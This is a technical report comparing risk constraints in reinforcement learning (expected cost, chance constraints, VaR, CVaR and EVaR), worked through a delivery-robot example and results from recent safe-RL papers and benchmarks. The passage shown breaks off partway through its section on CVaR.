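# Risk-constrained reinforcement learning: EVaR compared with expected-cost limits, chance constraints and CVaR

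## What does it mean to limit an agent's risk?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying them and observing the rewards or costs that follow. The agent usually looks for the behaviour with the highest expected, or average, reward or the lowest expected cost. Safe RL adds requirements about harm, and risk-constrained RL is the part of that field that sets a numerical limit on some measure of how bad the costs can get. The limit can apply to the expected cost, the probability of a bad event, or the tail of the cost distribution. Two tail measures are conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, and entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a more cautious measure that is never below CVaR at the same level.

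Good average performance is an incomplete goal for machines that can do damage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that achieves high throughput by flying too close to obstacles. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would happily ride in a self-driving car on the assurance that it does not crash on average. They also point out that a car whose only goal was never to crash would stay parked. A risk limit is a compromise between considering only the average and avoiding all risk.

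### A delivery robot as a decision process

A robot carries parcels through a building. Each run costs 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.09 (a delay) and 100 with probability 0.01 (a crash). The operator sets a limit of 30 and wants to judge the robot by the worst 5% of its runs. The expected cost of a run is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9.

More than half of that 1.9 comes from an event that happens once in a hundred runs. A robot that incurred a cost of exactly 1.9 in every run would have the same mean, but no operator would consider the two equally safe. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains that the expectation weighs each outcome only by its likelihood. The policy with the best average can therefore still be catastrophic in some runs.

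A run is a sequence of choices, and the standard model for it is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (where the robot is, how much battery remains), a set of actions (which corridor, what speed), a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The costs of one run add up to the total cost C. Where a problem has a single quantity, a reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

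A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and policies come in three types. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. For example, the agent might go slowly whenever it is near the loading bay. A Markov policy depends on the state and the time, so the agent might go slowly there after the fortieth step. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, so the agent might go slowly there if it has already lost time elsewhere in the run. With 10 states and 3 actions, a stationary policy that picks one action per state is a list of 10 entries, while a history-dependent policy must cover 243 million possible histories after five steps.

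Many papers also discount, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some factor γ below 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, and a common justification is that it represents the chance that the process stops. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that this justification holds for averages but not for risk. Suppose a process has one state, each step costs 1, and γ is 0.9. The discounted total is then 10 with certainty. If the process instead has no discount but stops with probability 0.1 after each step, the expected total is still 10, but the total exceeds 30 in about 4% of runs. Anyone concerned with tail risk therefore has to decide which of the two models describes the real problem.

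For expected cost, planning comes down to one equation, the Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the lowest expected discounted cost from state s onward. Then

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The best action is the one with the lowest immediate cost plus average future cost. The equation is valid because an average of averages is the overall average, so the planner can summarise everything that lies beyond the next state in one number. To solve it, a computer starts from any guess for V, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

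An optimal policy for expected discounted cost can always be stationary, because the minimising action depends only on the current state. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) warn in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that a risk-averse objective such as CVaR may have no stationary optimal policy.

### Three distinctions that are easy to blur

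A designer can put risk into the objective or into a constraint. In the first case, the agent minimises ρ(C), where ρ is a risk measure. In the second, it optimises an ordinary expected value, but only among policies that keep ρ(C) at or below a limit. If C measures only harm, a delivery robot that minimises ρ(C) does best by never leaving the depot, so the objective must also include the value of deliveries. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) argues against combining harm and value in this way. Its example is an industrial plant whose return is its yield, where it seems wrong to include the harm from an explosion in the same quantity. The paper therefore defines risk separately, as the probability of entering an error state, and keeps that probability under a limit.

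Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, add a practical reason for the constrained form. A traffic engineer can say what it means for a delay to stay under an hour with 99% likelihood, but the abstract parameter that sets the degree of caution in an exponential objective is much harder to choose. However, an agent that has reached the limit gains nothing from becoming safer. A designer can also place risk measures in both the objective and the constraints, as *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) does. Results for one form do not automatically apply to the other. Su and colleagues compute policies with the best possible EVaR, whereas the operator of the delivery robot wants as many deliveries as a limit of 30 allows.

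Chance in the environment (aleatory or aleatoric uncertainty) also differs from ignorance of the environment (epistemic uncertainty). *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) separates the two by the effect of data, because more observations reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. For example, the robot might skid by chance on one run in a hundred. Doubt about whether that is the true rate is epistemic, and a longer log would reduce it.

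A risk measure can apply to either, and the results mean different things. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the transition probabilities themselves as random. They average over chance within each candidate environment and apply the risk measure to the spread of those averages. Suppose the operator considers crash probabilities of 0.5% and 1.5% equally likely, with the chance of a delay fixed at 9%. The expected cost is then either 1.4 or 2.4, and the measure depends on those two numbers only. The crash that costs 100 has disappeared into the averages. Two papers can thus both optimise the CVaR of a return and guard against quite different things, so it is worth checking what is random in each. (An error in the model is a large subject of its own; a risk measure over chance alone takes the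 probabilities as correct.)

The remaining confusion is between harm during training and harm after deployment. Definitions of safe reinforcement learning differ on which they cover. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) refers to safety during learning "and/or" deployment, while *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) requires it during both. A proof that the finished policy crashes in at most 1% of runs does not limit the number of crashes during training.

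An agent can take many unsafe steps during training. In one task from *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), grass was unsafe ground. DRQV2, an algorithm that learned by acting in the task environment, spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best average return. Agents that trained entirely inside a learned simulator spent none, but this approach depends on the quality of the simulator. DRQV2's finished policy still sometimes strayed onto the grass because it was trained to maximise return, not safety.

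The learning algorithm also affects how safe an agent is during training. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty on harm while it learns the policy. The method violated its safety constraint significantly during training with both starting penalties tested, whereas two other algorithms, RL-SGF and CPO, maintained safety and recovered much faster from an unsafe start.

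Training is dangerous in large part because the agent does not know the environment's dynamics. Every action is then partly an experiment, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and an experiment can end in catastrophe. The paper's method keeps a set of plausible models and looks for policies that meet the safety constraints under the worst of them. A planner with a correct model needs no experiments, and much of the theory of EVaR assumes such a model.

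### From a distribution to one number

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of costs into one number. Majumdar and Pavone imagine a certification agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate, large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the costs that may arise. The risk ρ(C) is the size of that deposit. For the delivery robot, an agency that looked only at averages would ask for 1.9, and one that looked only at the worst case would ask for 100. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) describe the same two extremes for a rescue robot in rubble, where worst-case planning may find no acceptable path and average-case planning may choose a path that ends the mission.

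Many rules give an answer in between, and some of them are bad. A popular bad one adds the variance to the mean. Majumdar and Pavone test it on two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. Controller A costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and controller B costs 2, 2, 3 or 4, so B is never cheaper. Mean plus variance is 3.75 for A and about 3.44 for B, so the rule selects B. It penalizes A because A's one cheaper outcome increases the variance.

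In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For random costs X and Y, the properties are:

- *Monotonicity*: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A design change that makes no outcome worse can then never fail a safety review that the old design passed.
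- *Translation invariance*: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any fixed amount c. A known expense uses up exactly its own amount of the risk budget, so an engineer can compare ρ(C) directly with a limit such as 30.
- *Positive homogeneity*: ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for any k ≥ 0. A switch from euros to cents cannot change which of two designs is the safer.
- *Subadditivity*: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). An engineer who has assessed two subsystems separately can add the two figures and have an upper bound for the whole.

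Value-at-risk (VaR), a familiar risk measure, is not subadditive. It is the lowest cost level that the outcome exceeds with probability at most α. Suppose each of two independent lifts fails with probability 4%, at a cost of 100. At α = 5%, each lift has a VaR of 0. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100, which is more than the sum of the individual VaRs.

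Subadditivity is also the most debatable of the four. Majumdar and Pavone recommend it for high-level decisions, where a robot can spread its risks, but they doubt that it fits low-level control. For example, a humanoid robot's controller may penalise both tilting the torso and letting the gaze drift. Since the robot cannot do one task without the other, the sum of their separate risks has no clear meaning.

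Another property is law invariance, which means that a measure assigns the same risk to two costs with the same distribution, whatever events caused them. An engineer can therefore estimate the risk from a log of total costs, without a record of what caused each one. According to Benyamine and colleagues, measures without this property are harder to interpret. All the measures in the table below are law-invariant. The table follows Majumdar and Pavone, with EVaR added from Akella and colleagues and with one correction. The correction is to list mean plus variance as translation-invariant, which Majumdar and Pavone deny. Adding a constant to the cost shifts the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

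| Measure | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean plus variance | no | yes | no | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk measure (ERM) | yes | yes | no | no |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

EVaR builds on the ERM, (1/β) ln E[exp(βC)], an exponential average in which a larger β means more caution. A summary table in Su and colleagues mistakenly lists VaR as coherent; the two lifts are a counterexample.

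### Costs, tail levels and confidence levels

Notation differs between papers on these measures, so a setting that is cautious in one paper can be reckless in another. In this report, C is a cost, so higher values are worse and the dangerous tail is on the right. The tail level α is the share of outcomes, counted from the worst, that a measure covers, and a smaller α means more caution. The confidence level is 1 − α, so the delivery robot's tail level of 5% corresponds to a confidence level of 95%.

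Notation varies between papers. Hau and colleagues define their measures on rewards, so a higher value means less risk, and they note that their α corresponds to 1 − α in an earlier work they build on. Benyamine and colleagues define VaR with 1 − α where Hau and colleagues use α. Akella and colleagues write β for the tail share and call it a "confidence level", while most work on EVaR uses β for the caution parameter of the ERM. Prashanth and Fu use α for the limit itself, such as the operator's limit of 30. The names of policies also vary. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* uses "Markovian" for a policy that depends only on the current state, called a stationary policy above.

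You can tell what the parameter in CVaR or EVaR means by letting it go to zero. It is a tail level if the measure then approaches the worst case, and a confidence level if the measure approaches the mean.

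## What do limits on expected cost and on failure probability guarantee?

The most common safety requirement in RL is a limit on expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a reward r(s, a), a separate cost c(s, a) and a limit d. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward J(π) among the policies whose expected total cost J_C(π) is at most d. A problem can have several costs, such as collisions and battery use, each with its own limit. The main alternative is a limit on the probability of failure, which restricts how often runs fail but not how severe the failures are.

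### Solving a constrained MDP

If the states and actions are finite in number and the planner knows the transition probabilities, it can find an optimal policy exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the method to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The planner does not choose actions directly. It chooses x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Total reward and total cost are then weighted sums of these frequencies, and the problem becomes

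maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s, and

x(s, a) ≥ 0,

where ρ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s. The equation for each state is bookkeeping: visits to a state equal starts there plus arrivals from other states. Everything is linear in x, so ordinary linear-programming software can solve it. To turn the frequencies back into a policy, the agent takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′). (Kushwaha and colleagues scale x by 1 − γ so that it sums to one. The limit d then needs the same factor, which their version omits.)

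The resulting policy is stationary, but it may have to choose at random. Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. The fast route delivers 10 parcels a run and has the costs given earlier, 1.9 on average. The slow route delivers 6 parcels and never ends in a crash, but it has the same 9% chance of a delay, so its expected cost is 0.9. If the limit is 1.4, the robot can't always take the fast route. If it tosses a coin between the two routes, its expected cost is exactly 1.4 and it delivers 8 parcels on average. Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomised policies with problems that have several limits, but in this example a single limit is enough to make randomising necessary for the best result. A linear program with 10 states and one cost limit has an optimal solution with at most 11 non-zero frequencies, so if the agent visits every state, it needs to randomise in at most one.

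A learning agent usually has no model and cannot write down the linear program. It can instead put a price on cost. For a price λ ≥ 0, known as a Lagrange multiplier, the agent maximises the expected total of r − λc, which is an ordinary RL problem with no constraint. After each round of learning, it compares the cost it observed with the limit and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)),

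where η is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the two-route example, the fast route is worth 10 − 1.9λ and the slow route 6 − 0.9λ, so the fast route is better when the multiplier λ is below 4 and the slow route is better when it is above 4. Suppose λ starts at 0, η = 1.2, and the robot finds the best route for the current λ in every round. Each round then changes λ by 0.6. The robot takes the fast route for the first seven rounds, breaking the limit each time, and then alternates between slow and fast forever. Its average cost approaches 1.4, but it never settles on the coin toss between the two routes, and every second policy is still over the limit.

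Neural-network policies change more gradually, which reduces these swings but doesn't remove them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that this kind of learning can oscillate, and that the policy stays in violation if the multiplier reacts too slowly. The usual implementation is an actor-critic method, in which an actor network chooses actions and critic networks estimate how much more or less reward (A_R) and cost (A_C) each action leads to than usual. The actor then learns from A_R − λA_C. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline, applies this method to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.

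Much later work has focused on how to update the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost in the agent's objective. The basic rule adds up past violations, so it keeps raising the multiplier until the cost has dropped below the limit. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel reduced this overshoot with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool, which also reacts to the size of the current violation and to whether it is growing or shrinking. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the overall disturbance to the agent's cost and compensates for it. The paper shows that the basic and PID rules are, in form, special cases of this controller, which it tests only in simulation.

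Lagrangian methods do not restrict the cost of the policies the agent tries during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with an algorithm called CPO. In each iteration, the agent collects runs with its current policy and uses them to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies. It then moves to the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and that lie within a distance δ of the current policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The distance limit matters because the data cover only the states that the current policy visits, so the estimates become unreliable for policies that visit other states.

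Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's actions change the expected cost relative to the old policy. The guarantee is real but loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is d + 140, which is little comfort if d is 25. An update with a guarantee of no violation at all also exists, but Achiam and colleagues found that its steps would be too small to be practical.

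*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also points out that most benchmarks add up costs over a finite run without discounting, whereas CPO and related algorithms estimate discounted costs over an infinite one. In a simple task where the cost depended only on the agent's position along a line, the standard estimate of how an update would change the cost had a relative error above 1.0, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. The paper's method computes the change from gradients along the run, but it needs a simulator or learned model that supplies those gradients.

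### Results on current benchmarks

In *CRAX*, the broadest recent comparison, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe-RL methods, and plain PPO for reference, on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, 24 cases in all. The tasks include moving a humanoid forward under a low ceiling and keeping a walker from stepping on hazards. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward won the case.

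| Method | How it handles cost | Cases won | Cases safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | learned price | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | price set by a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | penalty that grows while the limit is broken | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | trust region, as in CPO | 6 | 83% |
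| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

No method was best in every respect. PPO-Lagrangian, despite its reputation for oscillation, exceeded the limit in only one of the 24 cases, but it rarely reached high rewards. P3O ranked first most often but was unsafe in more than a quarter of cases.

The ranking by reward also depends on tuning. On the task of pushing a block to a goal, changing one setting of the underlying PPO algorithm raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Cost was less sensitive to tuning, and for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS it stayed close to the limit under most settings. Comparisons based on few random seeds may also be unreliable, because the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds and still ±22% with five. When Tomilin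 and colleagues gave the agents camera images instead of sensor readings, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks, and the limit became harder to meet on the other three.

Other methods learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, which avoids new accidents during training. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study policies that take a desired reward and a desired cost as inputs, so an operator can change the cost limit without retraining. They show that the agent's behavior can move further from the request as the requested combination becomes rarer in the data. An operator who asks for high reward and low cost may get neither if the data contain few such runs. They therefore give good runs more weight during training and add a learned penalty on cost. This improved the trade-off between reward and cost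 on DSRL, a standard offline benchmark, but the method still limits only the average cost.

### What an average leaves open

Suppose that costs are never negative and that the expected cost is at most d. Runs that cost kd or more contribute at least kd × P(C ≥ kd) to the expectation, so

P(C ≥ kd) ≤ 1/k.

This is Markov's inequality, and it is the only guarantee an expected-cost limit gives about bad runs. If the delivery robot's operator limits the expected cost to 30, a cost of 300 or more can still occur in up to 10% of runs. A robot reaches this bound if it incurs a cost of 300 in one run out of ten and nothing in the others, because its expected cost is then exactly 30.

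By the same arithmetic, an agent that incurs a cost of 240 in every tenth episode and zero in the others averages 24, so it would count as safe in the CRAX benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate safety only through expected cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a more demanding test on Safety Gymnasium, an older suite of simulated robot tasks. It sets every baseline's cost tolerance to zero and reports a probability of safety alongside the reward, which shows whether a low average hides a few very bad runs.

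### Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event, and it matters a great deal whether the event is a failure at one step or a failure at any point in the run. Let F be the set of failure states, such as those in which the robot has hit something. A per-step chance constraint requires

P(sₜ ∈ F) ≤ δ for every step t,

while a whole-run, or joint, chance constraint requires

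P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) ≤ Δ.

A robot that meets a per-step limit of 1% can still fail in most of its runs. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. (A limit of exactly zero leads to reachability methods, which look for the states from which an agent can avoid failure altogether.)

The bad event can also be a total cost C above some limit ℓ. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) explains that requiring P(C > ℓ) ≤ α is then the same as limiting value-at-risk, VaR_α(C) ≤ ℓ. VaR is the lowest level that C exceeds with probability at most α, so if ℓ meets that condition, VaR cannot be higher than ℓ. Conversely, if VaR is at most ℓ, C exceeds ℓ no more often than it exceeds VaR, and therefore does so with probability at most α. A whole-run constraint on failure is the special case P(C > 0) ≤ Δ,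 with a cost of 1 for each failed step.

Chance constraints suit missions where the main concern is losing the vehicle. In *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram planned the landing and drive of a Mars rover concept as four successive decisions, aiming to drive as little as possible while keeping the probability of mission failure below a chosen bound. The usual alternative is a large penalty for failure. According to Tech Briefs' description of related work on Mars landings, such a penalty is arbitrary and cannot explicitly bound the failure probability. An engineer would have to adjust the penalty by trial and error until the resulting failure rate was acceptable.

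### Dividing a failure budget over a run

Constraints on a whole run are awkward for planners that work step by step. Ono, Pavone and colleagues point out in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* that ordinary constrained dynamic programming needs a constraint that is a sum of one-step terms, and the probability of failing at some point is not such a sum.

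The union bound supplies one. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

P(failure at some step) ≤ Σₜ P(failure at step t).

The probability of at least one failure during a run is no more than the sum of the failure probabilities at each step, so a planner can limit the whole-run probability by limiting this sum. For example, allowing each of 100 steps a failure probability of at most 0.01% keeps the whole-run probability at or below 1%, however the failures depend on one another.

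The bound makes the planner more cautious than required, by an amount that depends on the problem. With 100 independent steps that each fail with probability 0.01%, the true probability that a run fails is 0.995%, very close to the bound of 1%. The bound is much looser when failures last for many steps. The sum of the per-step probabilities is the expected number of failed steps, which equals the probability that a run fails multiplied by the average number of failed steps in a failing run. If a robot that strays into a forbidden zone stays there for ten steps, a sum of 1% means that only 0.1% of runs fail, so the planner has enforced a limit ten times stricter than the operator wanted.

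Splitting the risk budget evenly is also wasteful. Suppose that 10 of the robot's 100 steps go through a narrow doorway and 90 through a wide corridor. In the corridor, limiting the failure probability to 0.001% a step doesn't slow the robot. In the doorway, a limit of 0.01% forces it to crawl. The corridor steps use only 0.09% of the 1% budget, which leaves 0.91% for the doorway, or 0.091% a step. That is about nine times the even share of 0.01%, with the same guarantee for the whole run. This is risk allocation, which Tech Briefs names as a key idea behind the Mars work. To find a good allocation, a planner can start with an even split, then repeatedly move the unused allowance to the steps where the limit slows the robot and plan again. *Risk-bounded Programming on Continuous State* (Williams, 2016), an MIT lecture, lists a 2008 paper by Masahiro Ono and Williams on iterative risk allocation.

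A Lagrange multiplier can allocate risk across steps implicitly, as in the chance-constrained dynamic programming of Ono and colleagues. The planner adds a penalty λ for each failed step and solves the resulting unconstrained problem. It then raises λ if the expected number of failures exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Since the penalty is the same at every step, the planner accepts risk where doing so improves the objective most. Tech Briefs criticises a similar penalty, but here the algorithm sets it from the failure bound, so no engineer has to guess it. The penalty does not remove the waste from double counting, because the sum still counts every failed step.

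State augmentation turns the chance constraint into an ordinary expected-cost limit. The planner adds one bit to the state to record whether the run has already failed, and assigns a cost of 1 only when that bit changes. Each run's total cost is then 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is exactly the probability of failure. The linear program above can therefore solve the enlarged problem. If the first failure ends the run, as a crash might, the extra bit is unnecessary.

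A limit on total cost needs more memory, because the planner has to add the cost so far to the state. With a limit of 30, a delay that adds 10 is acceptable if the robot's total so far is 0, but not if it is already 30. If costs come in multiples of 10, the planner must distinguish totals of 0, 10, 20, 30 and anything higher, which turns 10 states into 50. The policy is stationary in the enlarged state but depends on history in the original one.

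The objective is flawed because it treats all totals above 30 as equivalent. Once a run has passed that limit, a policy that uses the enlarged state has no reason to avoid further cost, so an optimal policy will take a dangerous shortcut if it earns slightly more reward.

### Learning to keep failures rare

An agent that learns from samples must also estimate the probability of an event it rarely sees. Estimating a failure probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 runs, and for 0.01% it takes about a million. Tangri and Calliess show that if an algorithm counts violations in N runs and the true violation probability is p, the relative variance of its estimate grows in proportion to 1/(pN). As the agent becomes safer, a batch of the same size therefore gives a less accurate estimate relative to p.

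Their algorithm, Canary, avoids counting violations. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the tail of any distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

Every run with a non-zero cost helps to estimate the mean and variance, so the signal does not vanish as violations become rare. Canary requires the right-hand side, with t = ℓ − μ, to be at most α. Any policy that meets this condition also satisfies the chance constraint, so the condition is a safe approximation of that constraint, as are limits on CVaR and EVaR.

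Tangri and Calliess allowed a 2% probability of exceeding the cost limit and trained each method from 30 seeds on three tasks. On EcoAnt, where a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, Canary settled at a violation probability of 0.2%. CPO, run with a cost of 1 per violation, settled at 3.0%, and a version of CPO with a CVaR constraint settled at 3.8%. Canary's rates on the other two tasks were 1.1% and 1.6%, and it was the only method whose average violation probability was below 2% on all three. On each of those other two tasks, it still exceeded the 2% limit in 13% of the seeds.

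The margin reduces reward. On EcoAnt, Canary earned 81 and CPO earned 203, but CPO was over the limit. The comparison on IcyLake, a small grid with slippery tiles, is more informative because the CVaR version of CPO was right at the limit there, with an average violation probability of 2.0%. It earned 0.93, while Canary earned 0.67.

Canary's test is cautious because Cantelli's bound can be far above the true probability. The delivery robot's cost has a mean of 1.9 and a variance of 105.39, so the bound on the probability of a cost of 30 or more is 105.39 / (105.39 + 28.1²), or 11.8%. Under a 5% limit, the test would reject the robot even though the true probability is 1%. If costs can be negative, no tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. Markov's inequality, which needs only the mean but requires costs that are never negative, gives 6.3%, which is still above the limit.

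Assuming a convenient shape for the cost distribution is worse. If the trained agent's costs on EcoAnt had followed a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the violation probability would have been around one in a billion. The actual rate was about two million times higher.

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that learns to predict failure directly. It is designed for problems where the agent cannot see the full state and must act on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. The planner extends the AlphaZero family of game-playing programs, in which a neural network guides a search through possible futures. The network takes the current belief and outputs a recommended action and an expected return. ConstrainedZero adds a third output, the probability that the run will fail from this point on.

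During the search, the planner combines an action's immediate failure probability p with the network's prediction p′ for what follows, as p + (1 − p)p′. An action with an immediate risk of 0.2% and a later risk of 0.5% has a total risk of about 0.7%. The planner picks among the actions whose total risk is below a threshold. Because a fixed threshold can rule out every action, the planner raises the threshold after exploring an action riskier than the threshold and lowers it slightly after exploring a safer one, but it never applies a threshold stricter than the operator's target.

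ConstrainedZero needed its moving threshold to meet the failure targets in three tasks. In a navigation task with a target of 1%, it failed in 1% of 100 runs, while a version with a fixed threshold failed in 66%. In a model of underground carbon dioxide storage with a target of 5%, the rates were 5% and 69%. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task with a target of 1%, ConstrainedZero had no failures and the fixed version failed in 3% of runs. On the navigation task, Moss and colleagues also tested an otherwise similar planner that penalized failure, with penalties from 10 to 1,000. None of these penalties gave a better combination of return and safety than ConstrainedZero.

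These results are encouraging, but they do not establish a 1% failure rate. An agent with a true failure rate of 2.9% would still complete 100 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. The threshold can also rise above the target while the agent is planning, and Moss and colleagues accept that the safety level may then deviate from the target.

### The delivery robot under both limits

The delivery robot meets both kinds of limit. Its expected cost is 1.9, below the limit of 30. Its cost exceeds 30 only in a crash, which has a probability of 1%, below the allowed 5%. Its VaR is 10, the lowest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most 5%, since the cost exceeds 0 in 10% of runs and exceeds 10 in 1%.

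If a crash instead costs 1,000, perhaps because the robot now carries laboratory glassware, the expected cost rises to 10.9. The probability of a cost above 30 is still 1% and VaR is still 10, because neither depends on how severe the crash is. The table also includes a crash that costs 10,000 and a robot with frequent moderate losses.

| Robot | Expected cost (limit 30) | P(C > 30) (limit 5%) | VaR at α = 5% |
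|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9, passes | 1%, passes | 10 |
| Crash costs 1,000 | 10.9, passes | 1%, passes | 10 |
| Crash costs 10,000 | 100.9, fails | 1%, passes | 10 |
| Costs 31 in 90% of runs, otherwise 0 | 27.9, passes | 90%, fails | 31 |

The expected-cost limit does depend on the severity of a crash, but only weakly, since this robot violates it only if a crash costs more than 2,910. A robot whose cost exceeds 30 in nine runs out of ten can also satisfy the limit. That robot would violate the chance constraint, but the original robot would satisfy it however high the cost of a crash became.

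Chance constraints ignore severity, but this doesn't matter when every failure is equally severe. If every collision has the same cost K and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost is K times the probability of a collision, so limiting one limits the other. Any law-invariant risk measure then depends only on that probability and K, so a more elaborate measure adds no information and makes the requirement harder to explain to a regulator. Moss and colleagues also note that a target failure probability is intuitive to specify and is often the actual requirement in industries such as aviation.

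In *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) treat chance constraints and CVaR as complementary. They see chance constraints as a way to keep an agent out of undesirable states, and CVaR as a way to address the size of losses that accumulate over a run, such as an automated trader's losses.

Many events are binary only because someone has chosen a threshold. In the aircraft task, a failure is any encounter with a vertical separation of 50 metres or less when the time to collision reaches zero, so a pass at 49 metres counts the same as a direct hit, while a pass at 51 metres counts as a success. Treating all failures alike is reasonable if the threshold is meant to keep aircraft well apart. It is less reasonable for the delivery robot, whose crashes might scratch a wall or injure a person.

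## What does CVaR add, and how are agents trained with it?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst α share of runs. Unlike a chance constraint, a limit on CVaR accounts for how severe those runs are.

At a tail level of 5%, the delivery robot's worst runs are the 1% that end in a crash and 4 of the 9 percentage points that end in a delay. Their average cost is

CVaR = (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 28,

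so the robot passes the limit of 30. If a crash costs 1,000, CVaR is 208 and the robot fails. It fails as soon as a crash costs more than 110, compared with 2,910 under the expected-cost limit. The robot that costs 31 in 90% of its runs has a CVaR of 31 and fails too.

CVaR is often calculated by averaging all the runs that cost at least VaR. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who call CVaR "Average-Value-at-Risk" in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, point out that this method is valid for continuous distributions. For the delivery robot, it gives 19 instead of 28, because 10% of runs cost at least the VaR of 10, and that is twice the share that should be averaged.

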